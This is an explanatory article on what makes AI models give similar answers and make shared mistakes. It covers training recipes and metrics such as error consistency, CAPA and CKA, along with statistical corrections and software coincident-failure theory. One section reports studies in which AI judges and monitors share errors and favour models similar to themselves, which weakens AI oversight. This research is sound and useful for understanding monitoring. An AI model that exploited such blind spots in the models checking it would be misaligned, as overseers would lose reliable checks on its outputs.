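# How training choices affect the similarity of AI models

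## What does it mean for AI models to be similar, and why ask what causes it?

Two AI models are similar when they respond to the same inputs in much the same way. Comparisons of language models keep finding shared answers and shared mistakes, even though users often assume that models from different companies differ enough to check one another's work. The cause of this similarity is much less certain. It might be how developers design the models, the text they train them on, or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models might also agree simply because good models tend to give the right answer, and a question usually has only one right answer.

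### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few developers publish their whole training procedure, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

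The developer first chooses the model's architecture, which determines how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which parameters each token passes through. The K2 Team's 32B model has 64 layers and uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters on every token. Its 36B-A4B model has 48 layers and splits most of its parameters into "experts", only a few of which are used for each token, so each token uses about 4.7 billion parameters.

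The next stage is pretraining, in which a model that starts with random parameters repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Both of these models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages, then continued for a shorter period on more carefully chosen data. In post-training, which follows, the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two answers (preference training). For its largest model, the K2 Team also used reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the outcome of a task and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely.

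A training choice is any decision the developer makes about how to train a model, and the full set of choices is the training recipe. A run is one complete execution of a recipe. Two runs of the same recipe end with different parameters because parts of the process are random. The seed is the number that fixes those random parts. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pretraining runs of small language models, the seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

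Recipes also overlap between companies. The K2 Team took the number and width of the layers in three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and its two mixture-of-experts models follow a DeepSeek design. So the fact that two models come from different companies is fairly weak evidence that their recipes differ.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Developers usually summarise how well a model performs by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy measures how many questions a model gets right, but not which ones. Two models that each answer half the questions correctly could have the same half right, or opposite halves.

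Real models fall somewhere in between. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning tasks. Two of them, both versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. Yet one did better on questions about adjective order and the other on logical deduction. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such differences are. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines. Any two of these models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

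Differences between models can matter a good deal to anyone choosing one. Yang and Wang had eight models re-mark pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 with human markers.

The seed alone can produce some of this variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model, five times per task, changing only the seed. On a sentiment task, two runs gave the same answer 98% of the time. On COPA, a two-choice reasoning task, the runs averaged 73% accuracy and agreed on only 68% of the questions.

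### Outputs, activations and correlated failure

Everything so far concerns functional similarity, which is how alike two models' outputs are on the same inputs. Researchers also study representational similarity, which is how alike the models' activations are, the numbers their inner layers produce. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But matching outputs do not imply matching activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models with nearly identical output probabilities but highly dissimilar representations.

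Models with similar activations don't always give similar answers either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems, scoring the alignment between their activations from 0 to 1. At the middle layers, the score averaged 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one. In a separate check, untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 with one another, above the 0.612 for trained networks, so a high score is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing. When the concern is wrong answers, the relevant similarity is between the models' outputs.

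Even in outputs, similarity is not the same as correlated failure. Two models that agree on 95% of questions because both are right are very similar, and nobody should mind. The trouble comes when they fail on the same inputs more often than some stated baseline predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this down for two models that judge whether claims are true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which each model accepts a false claim, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

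$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors, counting each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0.

If two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong at a rate of $p_1p_2$, and the rest of their joint error rate is the excess. For example, suppose the models have error rates of 10% and 5%. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 0.5% of the false claims. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, both would be wrong on 5%, ten times as many, even though neither model's accuracy had changed. With a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 2.5%.

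Even when a question has more than two possible answers, models that get it wrong often choose the same wrong answer, which leaves no visible disagreement between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, and the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Models that check other models

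Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. Some users take the majority answer from several models, or keep a second model as a backup. These practices help only to the extent that the models make different errors. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

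Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$, into a count of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k=9$ judges and $\bar\phi = 0.391$, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of these answers may be defensible, because Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed with each other. But the result was almost the same, 2.0 votes, on a different task in which judges chose the better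 of two responses.

Shared errors also bias the scores that models give when they judge other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used a separate multiple-choice run to measure each judge's similarity to the models it marked, with a metric they devised that adjusts for accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version.

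Goel and colleagues found that similarity and marks were still correlated after controlling for accuracy. They controlled for it because a strong judge resembles other strong models and is right to give them good marks. The nine partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. Part of this remaining correlation may arise without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer.

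In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern with a tighter control, keeping the candidate the same and changing the judge. A candidate gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge came from its own model family. The more natural comparison, which keeps the judge the same and varies the candidates, was badly misleading. Its results tracked the candidates' quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95), and it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased. The two families showed the same gain when the candidate was held fixed.

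Some evidence of bias in AI judges weakens under similar controls. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that three of ten recent judges gave their own answers significantly higher raw scores and two gave them significantly lower ones, but the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues for a stricter baseline, based on how often a judge prefers an equally poor answer from an equally capable model. These results do not overturn the partial correlations, because a preference for one's own answers is narrower than a preference for similar models. They do give reason to suspect that controlling for overall accuracy misses other factors, such as the difficulty of particular questions.

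### Many institutions, one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists worry more broadly about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar fear is that they will all fail at once when conditions change, as fields planted with a single crop can when a new disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

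In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from a common pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both firms adopt it, their two hires are worse in total than if both had used their human evaluators.

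Suppose two firms hire in turn, and the algorithm is just accurate enough that the second firm, facing a rival that uses it, would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. The second firm would do better if both firms used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, both firms would strictly prefer it, but the second firm would still do worse than if both used human evaluators.

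Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms reach when each acts in its own interest. They regard this worst-case bound as reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half the value.

Similar models can also harm individuals. Someone who applies to ten banks has closer to one chance than ten if the banks' models make the same mistakes, which can happen even when the models are different. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with roughly 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of that gap isn't error, because any sensible ranking would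 put applicants who fit the job poorly near the bottom.

The remedy for shared mistakes depends on their source. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two sources in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. If a group of qualified people is missing from the training data, every model trained on that data may reject them, and the remedy is more data, because retraining with a new seed does little good. If the mistake depends on the seed, a few extra runs on the same data may be enough. Similarly, the common advice to choose a checker from another company in effect assumes that the company's recipe makes errors overlap. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another of their tests, that rate rose slightly.

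### Cause and association

Suppose a survey of released models finds that those whose developers used a certain data filter agree with one another more than the other models do. This is an association between the filter and similarity. The filter causes the similarity only if changing the filter, while keeping every other choice the same, would change how similar the models are.

The survey cannot show whether the filter itself makes models more alike. Perhaps only well-funded developers use the filter, and they also train for longer, so their models would have been strong and alike without it. Or perhaps the filter does make models more alike, but only by making each one better, since better models get more questions right and so agree on more of them. The central difficulty of the subject is that a training choice that makes models more alike may do so only because it makes them better.

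If the filter makes models more similar by making them more capable, that is still a real effect of the filter, but it calls for a different response than an effect that doesn't depend on capability. Developers who dropped the filter would get more varied but worse models, and few would choose that. If the filter instead steered models towards the same wrong answers at a given level of capability, developers could replace it and might lose nothing. The two possibilities are hard to distinguish by observing released models, because similarity of mistakes tends to rise with capability. Goel and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that establishing causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

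## How is the similarity of two models measured?

Scores for the similarity of two models' outputs differ mainly in what counts as agreement and how much of that agreement is attributed to chance. For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, including 6 where they choose the same wrong option. Exactly one model is right on each of the remaining 20.

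### Comparing outputs

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of questions on which both models give the same answer. Here it is $(70+6)/100$, or 76%. Raw agreement needs no answer key, but it rises with accuracy even when the models have nothing else in common. Suppose two models each answer a random set of questions correctly and pick a wrong option at random on the rest. They would agree on about 33% of four-option questions if both were 50% accurate, and on about 81% if both were 90% accurate.

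Error consistency subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. Independent models would match in this sense at a rate of

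$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and error consistency is the excess over this rate, as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, so error consistency is $0.12/0.32 = 0.375$. A value of 0 means that the models match as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the values in between in terms of copying. Two equally accurate models would score 0.375 if the second copied the first one's success or failure on 37.5% of questions and was independent on the rest. When accuracies are equal, the score also equals the ordinary correlation between the two models' errors.

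Error consistency does not depend on which wrong option the models choose. For that, Kim and colleagues used agreement when both err:

$$\frac{\text{questions on which both choose the same wrong option}}{\text{questions on which both are wrong}}.$$

In the example, this score is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If each model picked among the three wrong options at random, the score would be one third. This chance level falls as the number of options grows. It was 12.7% on one of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, where most questions have ten options. They preferred this score because it leaves out the questions that both models get right.

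It also leaves out how often the models fail together. Two models that were both wrong on only 5 questions, and chose the same option on 3 of them, would also score 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead divides by the number of questions on which at least one model is wrong. In the earlier example, this gives 6 out of 30, or 20%. This equals the original 60% multiplied by one third, the share of those 30 questions on which both models are wrong. This measure suits someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's errors, because each question that only one model gets wrong lowers the score.

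CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, is the metric that Goel and colleagues used in their study of AI judges. It has the same form as error consistency, but it counts different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For $N$ questions, observed agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x),$$

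where $p_1(o \mid x)$ is the probability that model 1 gives to option $o$ on question $x$. This is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{m_x - 1},$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that model $j$ gives to the correct option and $m_x$ is the number of options. CAPA is then $(c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c^p_{\text{exp}})$.

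When a model's probabilities are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others. With these hard predictions, observed agreement in the example is 0.76, chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.653$, and CAPA is about 0.31. On questions with only two options, CAPA with hard predictions equals error consistency.

The next table changes the example in three ways while keeping both models at 80%.

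| Pair of models | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Raw agreement | Error consistency | Agreement when both err | CAPA (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 6 | 76% | 0.375 | 60% | 0.31 |
| Always the same wrong option | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Never the same wrong option | 10 | 0 | 70% | 0.375 | 0% | 0.13 |
| Fewer joint failures | 5 | 3 | 68% | 0.06 | 60% | 0.08 |

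CAPA is the only chance-adjusted score here that responds to both changes, but it combines them into one number. It stays positive even for the pair that never chooses the same wrong option, because those models still answer the same questions correctly more often than independent models would.

Probabilities contain information that hard predictions leave out. Suppose two models are almost undecided between two options, one leaning 51% to 49% towards the first and the other leaning 51% to 49% towards the second. Their agreement is 0 based on hard predictions and 0.50 based on probabilities, which seems fairer. But using probabilities also makes CAPA sensitive to confidence. Suppose two models give identical answers to a set of two-option questions and are right on 80% of them. If each model puts all its probability on the answer it chooses, CAPA is 1. If each puts 80% there, CAPA is only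 0.26.

Goel and colleagues found that the option probabilities they used were well calibrated for models without post-training but overconfident for models tuned to follow instructions. A post-training method that only sharpened these probabilities could therefore seem to make models more alike. Comparing hard predictions, meaning the single option each model picks, is a sensible way to check for this.

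All these chance levels assume that wrong options are equally plausible and questions equally hard. Real benchmarks don't meet either assumption, and models' shared tendency to choose the most plausible wrong options on hard questions can raise every score in the table.

### Accuracy still affects the adjusted scores

Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency to separate the overlap of errors from accuracy. It does this only partly, because accuracy also limits the values that the score can take. Consider two models with 70% accuracy that never fail on the same question. Out of 100 questions, each is wrong on a different 30, so they match on the other 40. Independent models would match on 58, so error consistency is $(0.40-0.58)/0.42$, or about $-0.43$. Two models with 95% accuracy that never fail together match on 90 questions, and independent models would match on 90.5. Their score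 is about $-0.05$. When both models are more than 50% accurate, the general lower limit, which Geirhos and colleagues derived, is

$$\kappa_{\min} = \frac{\sqrt{2c_{\text{exp}}-1} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If a developer trained increasingly accurate pairs of models that never shared a mistake, their error consistency would still rise towards zero, which would look like growing similarity on a chart.

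Unequal accuracies also limit how high error consistency can be. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 70%, their error consistency is only 0.22 even if the weaker model makes every mistake the stronger one makes. When exactly one model is perfect, the score is 0, and when both are perfect, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues conclude that error consistency is straightforward to interpret only when the accuracies are well matched.

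Higher accuracy can also lower error consistency. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that each model has an unobserved score on each question and fails when the score falls below a threshold. It then relates chance-adjusted agreement to the correlation between two models' scores, which could reasonably be treated as their "real" similarity. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, error consistency is 0.33 for two models at 50% accuracy but only 0.20 for two at 95%.

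A change in accuracy can therefore raise or lower error consistency, depending on which underlying quantity stays fixed. CAPA has the same form and the same problem. If a new data filter raises two models' accuracy from 70% to 90% and their CAPA also rises, the chance adjustment alone isn't enough to conclude that the filter made their mistakes more alike.

### Comparing activations

Scores for representational similarity need the models' inner activations, which outside researchers can usually get only if the developer has released the parameters. Activations are also harder to compare than outputs, because the fifth neuron in one model has no particular connection to the fifth neuron in another, and the two models may have different numbers of neurons. The two most common scores avoid this problem by comparing how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another.

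Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The linear version of CKA works as follows.

1. Run both models on the same $n$ inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives a matrix $X$ for the first model and $Y$ for the second, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
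2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. For each model, multiply every pair of rows together (a dot product). The result is an $n \times n$ table of how similar that model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Both tables have the same size, even if one layer is wider than the other.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by a factor that makes the score 1 when the tables are proportional.

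In one formula,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each layer had a single neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons.

CKA stays the same if all of a model's activations are rotated or multiplied by the same number, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a score unaffected by any such stretch cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. However, a few neurons with very large activations can dominate the CKA score.

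Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less of the geometry. For each input, we find the $k$ other inputs whose activations are closest to it in the first model, do the same in the second model, and count how many inputs appear on both lists. The score is the average share:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}.$$

If the sentence "the cat slept" has ten neighbours in each model and three appear in both lists, that sentence contributes 0.3. The score depends only on which inputs make the lists, not on their distances, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) emphasises. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a much-discussed paper on whether models converge on a common picture of the world, adopted this score after CKA showed only a weak trend. It argued that CKA also requires models to agree on how far apart unrelated things are, such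 as an orange and Bill Gates, and that this agreement may not be critical.

Both scores have chance levels above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that nearest-neighbour overlap between unrelated activations averages $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The score therefore depends on both $k$ and $n$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it approaches 1 as $k$ approaches $n$.

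The CKA score expected by chance grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. This complicates the study of width as a training choice, because two wide models can score higher than two narrow ones without having more in common. Depth has a similar effect when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

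Gröger and colleagues correct for both by randomly shuffling one model's rows, so that the two models' rows no longer match by input. They then recompute the final score, including any search over layers. After many shuffles, they set zero at a level that few shuffled scores reach, and rescale the observed score so that its maximum remains 1.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared four language models of between roughly 0.25 and 7 billion parameters. Three of them (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) read text in one direction only. The fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder that reads in both directions. For one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the study also scored untrained copies with random parameters. Besides CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, it used Procrustes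 analysis, which rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. At the middle layers, the results were:

| Models | Nearest-neighbour overlap | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |

Training made these two models far less alike according to CKA and Procrustes, but three to six times more alike according to nearest-neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models, which would dominate the CKA and Procrustes scores and could explain why those scores are so low after training. The untrained models' scores may be high for the reason Gröger and colleagues give, since the comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts and the layers have hundreds of neurons.

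The scores also gave different results for architecture. CKA alone would have suggested a clear effect, with similar architectures producing similar activations. It was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the three one-directional models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.19–0.43 among the three and 0.10–0.40 between them and FLAN-T5, so the two ranges were largely the same. A comparison of four small models can't establish which result is right, and Cárdenas Piepereit chose nearest-neighbour overlap as the main score only after seeing problems with the others.

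### Noise, and Spearman's correction for it

Even a well-chosen score is an estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set of 100 questions would give a somewhat different result. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

Data noise makes similarity scores imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimate this imprecision with a bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this many times to see how much the score varies. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide in their simulations. For the 100-question example at the start of this section, a standard approximation gives an interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.60.

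Agreement when both models err is measured less precisely, because it rests on just 10 questions. Agreement on six of the ten is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%, which includes the chance level of one third. Better models make fewer joint errors, so this score becomes less precise as models improve unless the benchmark gets larger or harder.

Prediction noise is different because it also biases the result. Suppose we ask two models each question several times, record how often each fails on it, and correlate these failure rates across questions. Random variation in the answers makes this correlation weaker than the correlation between the models' underlying failure rates. Adding questions won't remove this bias, because the failure rates measured on the new questions are just as noisy.

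The usual remedy is Spearman's correction, which dates from 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measurements' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}.$$

A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation across questions that is real and would reappear if we measured again. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives an example in which one model's failure rates have a reliability of 0.80 and another's have a reliability of 0.90. Even if the two models have identical underlying tendencies to fail, we should expect their measured failure rates to correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90} \approx 0.85$. To correct an observed correlation, we divide it by this limit, so 0.51 becomes $0.51/0.85 = 0.60$.

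To estimate reliability, researchers often split each model's attempts into two halves and correlate the halves. Each half contains less data than the full set, so they adjust the result, $r$, upwards to $2r/(1+r)$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to interpret a negative result. Irrelevant text in the prompt changed several models' answers, but the questions affected in one model had almost no correlation with those affected in another. All eight models had reliabilities of at least 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, so noise could not have hidden a true correlation of 0.30, which would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

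The corrected similarity value can describe two particular models or the recipes used to train them, depending on what the researcher repeats. Collecting repeated answers from two finished models corrects only for randomness in how those two models answer. To support a claim about training recipes, the researcher needs to repeat the training run with new seeds, because each recipe could have produced many different models.

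The correction assumes that the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in the other. This assumption fails if, for example, both measurements use the same random sample of sentences. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that sharing a sample slightly inflated the agreement between two small models, by 0.035.

A more serious problem arises when reliability is low, because dividing by an uncertain number close to zero can give almost any answer. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the correction to two scores of how difficult images are for a classifier to learn, each averaged over two training seeds. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000. They also proved that using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve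 this problem.

Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval to keep the result bounded. In simulations with 500 units, this method reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 with no correction to 0.048. Training budgets often allow only two or three runs per recipe, in which case it may be better to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the reliabilities.

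## How much agreement would independent models show?

To judge whether two models agree too much, we need to know how much they would agree if they were independent. A null model is a statistical estimate of that amount. Error consistency and CAPA use a simple null model that treats all questions as equally hard, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can produce a high score even when the models are independent.

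Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance of answering a hard one correctly, and they succeed or fail independently on each question. Both models are 70% accurate overall, so the simple null model predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the questions. They match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, which is 70.5% overall. Error consistency is therefore $(0.705-0.58)/0.42$, or about 0.30, even though the models are independent on every question.

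Now suppose both developers adopt a data filter that raises accuracy on the easy half to 100% and changes nothing on the hard half. Error consistency rises to about 0.38, but only because the filter widens the accuracy gap between the easy and hard questions. The filter doesn't make the models' mistakes more alike. The models are still independent on every question, and they fail together slightly less often than before, on 15.13% of questions rather than 15.25%.

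### Coincident failures in software

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into the same problem in the 1980s. To guard against programming mistakes, they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that they found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

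A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why we should expect this. They treat the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might have written. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input $x$. Inputs with a high $q(x)$ are difficult ones. For software that flies an aircraft, Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of landing in severe wind shear. Two programs drawn independently both fail on input $x$ with probability $q(x)^2$, and averaging over inputs gives

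$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q(X)^2] = \big(E[q(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(q(X)\big).$$

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the squared mean. The variance of difficulty is added to this and can never be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if this variance is zero, meaning that every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

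In the benchmark example, the mean failure rate is 0.30 and the variance of difficulty is 0.0625, so both models fail together on $0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525$ of the questions. Because the two accuracies are equal, error consistency is the correlation between the models' errors. This correlation is the variance of difficulty divided by $0.30 \times 0.70$, so error consistency is $0.0625 / 0.21 \approx 0.30$, as before. The score in this example therefore measures only how unevenly difficulty is spread across the questions.

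The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues work through a small example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs predicts that both would fail on about 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times as high. This is because the same 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, so all the failures occur on the remaining 1%. The failures of strong language models on an easy benchmark are probably concentrated in a similar way.

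A training recipe also defines a population of models, one for each seed. For a given recipe, $q(x)$ is the share of runs that fail on question $x$. Two runs with different seeds are independent draws from this population, but they will fail together more often than you would expect from their accuracies alone. $q(x)$ depends on the recipe as well as the question. The theory treats a high failure rate as difficulty, whether the problem is hard for anyone or the training data contain a popular wrong answer to it.

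### What changes when the recipes differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams write by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q_A(X)]\,E[q_B(X)] + \text{Cov}\big(q_A(X), q_B(X)\big).$$

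A covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when each method is strong where the other is weak. Suppose recipe A gives the 95% and 45% accuracies from the benchmark example, and recipe B gives 45% on the first half and 95% on the second. Both models are still 70% accurate, but they fail together on only 2.75% of the questions, and their error consistency is about $-0.30$.

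A negative correlation between difficulty functions is possible in theory but hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived.

The theory also helps to clarify what it means to vary a training choice. Suppose we train many models with recipe A and many with recipe B, where the two differ in a single choice. We then compare how often two models fail together when they share a recipe and when they don't. A little algebra shows that

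$$\frac{P(AA) + P(BB)}{2} - P(AB) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(q_A(X)-q_B(X))^2\big],$$

where $P(AB)$ is the probability that a model from A and a model from B both fail. The right-hand side is zero only if the choice leaves the failure rate on every question unchanged. Difficulty that the two recipes have in common cancels out, so this comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate how hard each question is.

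It doesn't remove the effect of capability, though. If B is better than A on every question, the right-hand side is positive even though B has no distinctive weaknesses. Diversity can also make a pair less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when method B is much less reliable than A, an AB pair may fail together more often than an AA pair, however different the two methods are.

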